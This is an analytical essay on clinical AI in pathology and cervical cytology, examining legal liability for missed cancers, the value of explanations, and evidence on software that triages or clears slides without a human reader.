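Suppose software ranks 40 regions on a slide and puts a small cancer 31st. The pathologist examines only the first ten, sees nothing wrong and signs a benign report. Depending on the country, the patient could have a claim against the pathologist, the hospital or the software maker.

The pathologist is the most obvious target of a negligence claim, which usually depends on whether the doctor's work fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague. The US label for such a tool would say that users must evaluate the slide fully, which makes stopping after ten regions hard to defend. eCFR's *Pathology Instrumentation and Accessories* (2026) similarly requires the scanner's label to say that a qualified pathologist is responsible for making sure the interpretation is valid. These statements don't decide a lawsuit, but the other parties would certainly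 quote them.

The hospital is often liable for the negligence of its employees, though many US pathologists work for independent groups. It may also be at fault itself, for example if it bought a tool without testing it on its own scanner, or set a workload that assumed pathologists would read only the top regions. With such a workload, a pathologist who read only those regions did what the hospital had planned for, and the label would count against the hospital too.

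The maker may be liable if the software was defective or its warnings were inadequate. In the United States, clearance through the equivalence route generally doesn't protect a maker from claims under state law, as the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). But makers can argue that they warned the doctor, who was responsible for passing the warning on or guarding against the risk.

EU law will soon be more favourable to patients. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient must show a defect, harm and a link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court can presume one when the patient shows that it is likely. The maker's liability to the patient isn't reduced if someone else, such as a pathologist,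 contributed to the harm.

Proving a defect could still be hard. Paige's software missed the cancer on 17 of 311 cancer slides in the FDA's test, so a single miss may be within the performance the maker promised. A pattern of misses would make a stronger case, for example if the maker knew that the miss rate was high on one type of scanner and left this off the label.

### Do explanations make accountability possible?

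Supporters of explainable tools argue that a pathologist can fairly be held responsible only if they can check the software's reason. They can examine a marked region or a list of features, but they have to accept or reject a bare label blindly. SpIntellx makes this argument for HistoMapr, and it works well for false alarms. If the software marks a harmless gland as cancer, a pathologist can look at the gland and reject the result, so signing a cancer diagnosis without looking at the marked tissue is an avoidable mistake.

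The opposing view is that explanations shift blame to a person who could not realistically have caught the error. A stored explanation is evidence that the pathologist had a chance to notice the error, even if that chance was not realistic. In CONFIDENT-B, one pathologist missed a micrometastasis that the software had outlined. A log would make this look like carelessness, although a specimen could have more than 100 outlines, most of them around harmless tissue. Cancers that the software misses are even harder to catch. In the example of the 31st region, an explanation of the first ten regions would not have helped.

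Rienda, Vale and colleagues (2024), in *Using artificial intelligence to prioritize pathology samples*, describe a case that supports both sides. They ran a test version of Paige Pan Cancer, which looks for cancer in many organs, on 62 old cases from a laboratory in Porto. The laboratory had reported one of these, a prostate removed after radiotherapy, as free of cancer. The software flagged it, and extra staining revealed a cancer about a millimetre wide, but the software's crosshair was on benign glands elsewhere on the slide.

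A pathologist who checked only the crosshair would have seen healthy tissue and could reasonably have dismissed the alert. The log would have recorded a correct warning that a human ignored. Rienda and colleagues suspected that a difference between scanners had shifted the mark, but the software gave no further explanation of its result. A faithful heatmap might have led the pathologist to the cancer, which is a good reason both to provide better explanations and to avoid blaming someone for rejecting a bad one. The researchers deliberately tested the software beyond its intended use, since Paige designed it for biopsies. A hospital that did the same in routine work would carry more of the responsibility.

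I think the second view is stronger for missed cancers and the first for false alarms. Both depend on whether a competent pathologist could have caught the error under the same conditions, which a hospital can test. It could mix the slide into other pathologists' normal work, with the same software output and time pressure, without telling them that anything went wrong. If most of them find the cancer, the original pathologist probably made an individual mistake. If most miss it, the problem is more likely to be the tool or the workload.

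Such a test requires a record of exactly what was on the screen. Article 26 of the AI Act requires hospitals to keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period, but a missed prostate cancer may not be discovered for years.

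## Do the tools assist or replace? Software that clears slides without a human reader

When software clears a slide, no pathologist sees the tissue, the heatmap or any other explanation, so a log of what was on the screen doesn't help. This makes slide clearing the most difficult case for the promise that AI will assist pathologists without replacing them.

"Replace" can mean several things. Software may take over a task, such as counting dividing cells, while a pathologist still reads the slide. It may take over the whole reading, so that nobody looks at the slide. Or it may take over so much work that hospitals employ fewer people. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the workload of medical diagnosis through artificial intelligence*, reviewed 51 studies and found 13 in which the AI made the diagnosis independently. None of those 13 was in pathology. The software in the pathology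 studies mostly supplied supporting material, so most of the evidence concerns software taking over tasks.

People who think pathologists will stay in charge rely on some mix of five premises:

1. A diagnosis needs clinical context. Dammak and colleagues hold this about software that delivers the final diagnosis. Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, add that a pathologist in doubt can order deeper slices or another stain, which software can't yet do.
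2. Each tool recognises only a few diseases. *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (2024) gives this as the reason why a person currently has to confirm every slide.
3. A pathologist and a tool together do better than either alone, as Kiani and colleagues concluded from their liver study.
4. A person has to be responsible for the diagnosis. SpIntellx, for example, keeps the pathologist in control of the final decision.
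5. There are too few pathologists, so software will fill gaps and not take jobs. Patel, Parwani and Satturwar (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology*, expect AI to automate about 80% of routine measurement by 2030 and help to cover a workforce shortfall of about 40%.

Cervical screening is a good place to start testing these premises, because US regulators allowed software to clear cervical slides in 1998.

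### Up to a quarter of slides with no human review

In a cervical smear, or Pap test, a nurse or doctor collects loose cells from the neck of the womb. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory specialist who is usually not a doctor, then searches the slide for abnormal cells, which appear on only about one slide in 20. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* describes two designs for automating the search, one that screens slides without a cytotechnologist and one that works alongside one.

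AutoPap, made by the company NeoPath, began as a checker. The FDA approved it in September 1995 for rescreening slides that people had already read. A year later, according to The Gray Sheet's *Neopath AutoPap*, an FDA advisory panel recommended against letting it do the first screening and asked for prospective studies. NeoPath then ran one with more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories (Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* gives the figures), and the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions. The FDA approved the new use in May 1998 on these terms, which beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* reproduces:

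- The software could mark up to 25% of the slides it processed as needing no further review.
- It had to pick out at least 15% for a second manual review.
- Laboratories could not use it on slides that they had classed as high-risk.

For every 100 slides, the software removed up to 25 readings and added at least 15 for the slides it rated most suspicious.

The best test of this arrangement came later, in *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a randomised trial in Greater Manchester with samples from 73,266 women. About two thirds of the slides were read both by hand and with automation. AutoPap's successor, FocalPoint, marked 22% of its slides as needing no further review. Those slides accounted for only 3.1% of the cases of serious precancer or cancer that the trial detected.

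About 1.5% of the women in this part of the trial had serious precancer or cancer. Among 10,000 such women, the software would clear 2,200 slides and miss about five of 147 cases, or roughly one missed case for every 480 slides cleared. Kitchener and colleagues called the function very reliable and found that it saved money even if laboratories kept a quick manual check.

*A retrospective validation of the FocalPoint GS slide profiler NFR technology* (2019), a Welsh study, followed women for three years after a negative result. Women whose slides the software had cleared had about half as many precancers as women whose slides people had read as negative, and a similar rate of cancers. The software cleared only the 18% of slides that looked safest, while the human group included all the harder negatives, so the result doesn't show that the software reads better than people. Every slide in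 both groups had a second, quality-control screen, so the study didn't test the software without a human check. The system went into routine use in Wales in October 2012. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh programme, reports that only about 20% of the samples the software identified as negative needed a manual check before the report went out.

### Twenty-two fields and the rest of the slide

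The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved in 2003, looks much more like assistance. It picks 22 microscope fields on every slide and moves the microscope to each in turn. The cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative if nothing in those fields looks abnormal, but otherwise has to examine the whole slide.

Cytyc's label, *ThinPrep Imaging System*, says the device is meant to "assist in primary cervical cancer screening". Yet most slides could be reported as negative without anyone looking outside the 22 fields.

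The FDA also doubled the daily limit, from 100 slides read by hand to 200 with the system, which leaves 2.4 minutes per slide in an eight-hour day. The evidence for the higher limit was weak, because the highest daily averages in the approval trial came from people who had screened for less than five hours a day, with their figures scaled up to eight hours (Elsheikh, 2012).

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, tested the effect of faster screening. Three cytotechnologists in Indiana screened slides at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three weeks, then with a target about 15% higher for two weeks. Their colleagues rescreened every slide.

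| | Usual pace | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Misses found on rescreening | 11 | 21 |

In interviews afterwards, the three said that at the higher speeds they stopped glancing beyond the edges of the 22 fields, although their laboratory encouraged it. They also said they ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. Two used a timer to keep pace.

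The study was small, and the rise in misses could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Most of the drop in abnormal reports was in the vaguest category, atypical squamous cells. The remaining cases in that category were more often positive for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, so some of the reports that disappeared were probably false alarms. But the final pace was far below the legal limit of 200.

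The study shows how region triage can turn into replacement without any change to the software. At the usual pace, a person looked quickly at the tissue outside the marked fields, but at the faster pace no one did, so the software had in effect cleared it. The same could happen with ranked regions on a biopsy if a busy pathologist opens only the first few.

Defenders of these systems reasonably reply that the person still makes every decision and can open the whole slide at any time. People searching by hand also skip tissue, and the software is better at finding a few small abnormal cells among thousands of normal ones. Defenders attribute the problem to workload, since Elsheikh and colleagues' own review of earlier studies found that below 100 slides a day, detection with the system was at least as good as by hand.

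That defends the software better than it defends the way laboratories use it, since much of the time saved comes from not searching the rest of the slide. In the Manchester trial, automation-assisted screeners read 60% to 80% more slides a day than manual screeners but detected 8% fewer of the serious cases. In most of the missed cases, the screeners overlooked abnormal cells in fields that the software had presented, so stopping at the marked fields was not the main reason for the lower detection. The screeners also tended to find the assisted work more monotonous.

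In this trial, screeners using the software did worse than screeners working alone, but the software was reliable at clearing slides without a human reader. The comparison is a little unfair, because the software cleared only the easiest slides and the screeners had to judge the rest. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against assisted reading but thought that automated clearing could be worthwhile.

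A laboratory that uses region triage on tissue could calculate each month, from its viewing logs, what share of the unmarked tissue its pathologists view. If that share falls as the workload rises, the tool is replacing part of the reading, regardless of how it is labeled.

### What happened to the screeners

The number of people screening cervical slides fell, but software was probably not the main cause. Roberson, Russell and colleagues (2025) report that the number of US cytotechnologists taking the required proficiency test in cervical screening has dropped by 27% since 2005, and that new certifications are down by about 56%. MLO's *Emerging education program assists cytotechnologists in a changing landscape* (2016) attributed the shrinking workload to longer gaps between tests, faster computer-assisted screening and the arrival of HPV testing as the first test. The US figures don't show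 how much each factor contributed.

In other countries the cause is clearer. When Australia switched to HPV testing, many laboratories made most of their cytologists redundant, according to interviews in *The early impacts of primary HPV cervical screening implementation in Australia*. *Change for Cytology*, an article in the UK professional magazine The Biomedical Scientist, predicted that the same switch would cut the number of cervical cytology laboratories in the UK by around 80%. *Cervical Cytology Workforce Survey 2024* (Cropper, 2024) received replies from all 11 laboratories that remain in England, Scotland and Wales. One handles 570,399 samples but only 64,041 slides, because most women test negative for HPV and nobody needs to look at their cells.

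A chemical test therefore removed the need for the slide as well as the reader, which two decades of image analysis had not done.

The cuts didn't end the shortage. The Australian switch started seven months late, and some laboratories had to hire or train screeners when few were available. Laboratories in Cropper's survey report unfilled staffing needs, and *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, a 2026 study of a newer system, still describes the supply of cytologists as one of the main constraints in the United States. Few people train for a job they expect to disappear, so a field can cut staff and run short within a few years.

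### Three attempts to clear tissue slides

Researchers have tested the same idea on old biopsy cases by comparing the software's results with the known diagnoses. The table gives the share each program could have cleared.

| Software | Tested on | Could have cleared | Disease among the cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGUANA | 5,054 bowel slides | About 60% | 220 abnormal slides, including one definite adenocarcinoma |
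| Anomaly detector, stomach | Berlin stomach biopsies | 36% | None, by choice of threshold |
| Anomaly detector, colon | Berlin colon biopsies | 4% | None, by choice of threshold |
| Paige Prostate | 579 prostate biopsy samples | 65% | Two samples with cancer |

**IGUANA** is a program designed to report on normal bowel biopsies automatically. It maps the glands on a slide as a network and measures 25 features of their shape, cells and spacing. It missed 10.4% of the abnormal slides, and about one in 14 of the slides it called normal was abnormal. It got at least one slide wrong for 7.9% of the 2,080 patients.

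Evans and colleagues then asked how each error would have affected the patient, which few studies do. They could fully assess 129 cases, and in 114 of them (88.4%) the patient would have come to no harm. Often another biopsy from the same patient was correctly flagged, or the missed lesion was a low-risk polyp that the doctor had already removed. Ten patients would have had minimal harm (such as a delay of under three months), three minor harm, one moderate harm and one major harm. If the cases they couldn't fully assess were similar, about nine in every 1,000 patients would have come to some harm.

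That figure is more useful than the error rate, although the reviewers knew the true diagnoses and had to imagine what doctors would have done. The adenocarcinoma consisted mostly of signet ring cells, the type that 10 of 16 unaided pathologists missed on one slide in the stomach study.

Some of the errors show that an explanation is of little use when nobody reads it. On one slide, IGUANA's overlay correctly coloured a small patch of precancerous glands red, but the program classified the whole slide as normal because the rest of it was. A pathologist who glanced at the overlay would probably have caught the mistake, but the tool is meant to clear slides without a pathologist looking at them.

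**Anomaly detection.** Researchers in Berlin and Munich started from the problem that most diseases are too rare to supply enough training slides. In stomach and colon biopsies, ten common findings cover about 90% of cases, and 56 different diseases share the rest. Their software learns only what is common:

1. Collect patches showing the common findings in, say, the stomach.
2. Collect patches from other organs, such as the prostate, kidney and liver, to stand in for anything unusual.
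3. Train a network to tell the two groups apart.
4. On a new slide, give each patch a score for how unusual it looks, and average the highest-scoring 10% of patches.

A slide with a low average goes into the "nothing unusual" group. The software had no examples of the rare diseases in training, but it gave high scores to carcinomas, lymphomas, sarcomas and melanomas that had spread.

The averaging in step 4 is a possible weak point. If a tumour fills 1% of the patches and scores 1.0, and the other patches in the top 10% score 0.1, the average for that top 10% is only 0.19.

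How much the software can clear depends on how many misses a hospital will accept. It cleared 36% of stomach cases with no misses, 52% at 99% sensitivity, and 73% at 95% sensitivity. For colon cases, the figures were only 4%, 5% and 38%, mainly because of a harmless discoloration of the bowel lining and a bacterial infection that usually needs a special stain. Without those two conditions, the software could clear 22% of colon cases with no misses.

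The researchers' claim that up to a third of biopsies with common findings could be diagnosed automatically "without the risk of missing" rarer diseases is too strong. They set the threshold on the same slides they used to test it, and had only 200 unusual slides across both organs. If about half were from the stomach, a tool that misses 3% of such slides would still have about a one in 20 chance of catching them all. A slide that passes isn't necessarily normal either, because common findings include chronic gastritis. A second program or a person would have to identify which common finding it shows.

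**Paige Prostate.** *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* is the strongest of the three studies. It covered 100 consecutive patients in Brazil, half of whom had cancer. The software called 379 of 579 samples benign. Two of these had cancer, but in both patients it flagged another sample, so no patient with cancer would have gone undiagnosed. Two experienced pathologists reading together initially missed 11 samples that had cancer or needed follow-up, and the software flagged all 11.

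The researchers, some of whom worked for Paige, estimated that pathologists would save 65.5% of their time if they read only the flagged samples. This figure is the share of samples the software cleared, so it assumes that benign samples take as long to read as the others. The researchers also estimated that at least 60 of every 100 patients could skip a full review, assuming that 12.1% of patients have cancer, a rate taken from national cancer statistics. In the study itself, half of the 100 patients had cancer, and 39 of the 100 had no flagged sample.

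### A thousand biopsies

A hospital would have to weigh the reduction in reading against the cancers missed. Suppose, hypothetically, that 400 of 1,000 biopsies have cancer, and the software has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 388 cancers and 30 benign biopsies, so pathologists read 418 biopsies instead of 1,000. Of the 582 biopsies it clears, 12 have cancer, or about one in 49.

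Whether 12 missed cancers is too many depends on how many the pathologists would miss without the software. The Paige study cites a miss rate of 1% to 4% for prostate biopsies but describes the data as scant. In the reader study by Raciti and colleagues, unaided pathologists missed 11.3%, although they couldn't order stains.

| How the laboratory works | Biopsies read by a person | Cancers missed |
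|---|---|---|
| Pathologists read everything and miss 1% | 1,000 | 4 |
| Pathologists read everything and miss 4% | 1,000 | 16 |
| Pathologists read everything and miss 11.3% | 1,000 | 45 |
| Software clears 582, pathologists catch every flagged cancer | 418 | 12 |
| Software clears 582, pathologists miss 4% of flagged cancers | 418 | 28 |

The last row matters because clearing adds the software's misses to those that pathologists make on the remaining biopsies. A program that misses 3% therefore can't be compared directly with a person who misses 4%. The flags would probably help the pathologists, who might also have missed some of the 12 themselves. Pathologists would have to read the cleared slides without knowing the software's verdict to find that out. In the Brazilian study, they had recognised both cancers that the software missed.

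The trade-off is different when cancer is rare. If 40 of the 1,000 biopsies have cancer, the same software clears 913 and misses about one cancer. Cancer is rare in biopsies from the first part of the small bowel, for example. In the *Duodenal Biopsy Audit*, 74% of 6,245 such biopsies were normal and 0.64% were cancerous or precancerous.

### What is allowed in December 2026

None of the US-authorised tissue tools may clear slides without a human reader. Outside the US, the position is harder to establish. Patel and colleagues describe six commercial prostate products as tools for detecting, grading or measuring cancer. In December 2025 they called the frameworks for fully autonomous diagnosis underdeveloped. A laboratory could still be clearing tissue slides under its own validation without publishing anything about it.

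So far, hospitals have been more willing to use software with this kind of accuracy to triage cases than to clear slides without a human reader. Mayall, Goodhead and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-based triage of large bowel biopsies can improve workflow*, tested software on a reporting backlog at an NHS hospital in Somerset. Its sensitivity for tumours was 97.6% and its specificity 93.0%, close to the figures in the invented example. The software only helped decide which cases to report first, and pathologists corrected its labels as they worked.

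### How the five premises hold up

The need for clinical context is a strong argument against software that makes the final diagnosis. In the duodenal audit, 227 biopsies showed extra immune cells in the lining and nothing else, and 33 of those patients turned out to have an overall picture of coeliac disease, which the tissue alone could not establish. The argument is weaker against software that only clears slides, because a laboratory can first use the context to decide which slides the software reads. The audit looked for words on the request form that should keep a biopsy away from the software, much as AutoPap's terms excluded high-risk slides.

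The premise that tools are narrow is the most outdated. Patel and colleagues report that broad models trained on millions of slides now match specialised ones for single organs, and the anomaly detector flagged cancers it had not been trained on. But faint changes are still a problem. IGUANA and the anomaly detector work very differently, yet both had trouble with the same bacterial infection and with forms of colitis that can look almost normal. Five of the 15 patients whom IGUANA's errors would have harmed had colitis of this kind. Broader models may not fix this if the routine stain barely shows the disease.

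Whether people and tools do better together depends on which slides the person reads. In Raciti and colleagues' study, assisted pathologists had higher specificity than the software alone but slightly lower sensitivity, and the Brazilian pathologists showed the same pattern. People added most by rejecting false alarms, which they can do only on flagged slides. This favours letting software clear slides without a human reader when it is very sensitive, but not when it misses one abnormal slide in ten, as IGUANA does.

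Someone can be responsible for a slide that no person has read. Under AutoPap's US terms, trained staff worked under a qualified supervisor who was responsible for the system as a whole. This arrangement works if the laboratory accepts the blame for errors on cleared slides and regularly checks a random sample of them, but not if a pathologist has to sign a report on tissue that nobody has examined. Current labels require the pathologist to evaluate the full slide, so they don't allow software to clear slides without a human reader.

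The shortage of pathologists makes redundancies unlikely for now, but the Paige researchers give it as a reason for pathologists to stop reading benign slides. A shortage can also shift work to other staff. In 2018 the American Society of Cytopathology told a US government advisory committee that, as the number of pathologists declined, some of their duties had passed to cytotechnologists, whose own numbers were falling.
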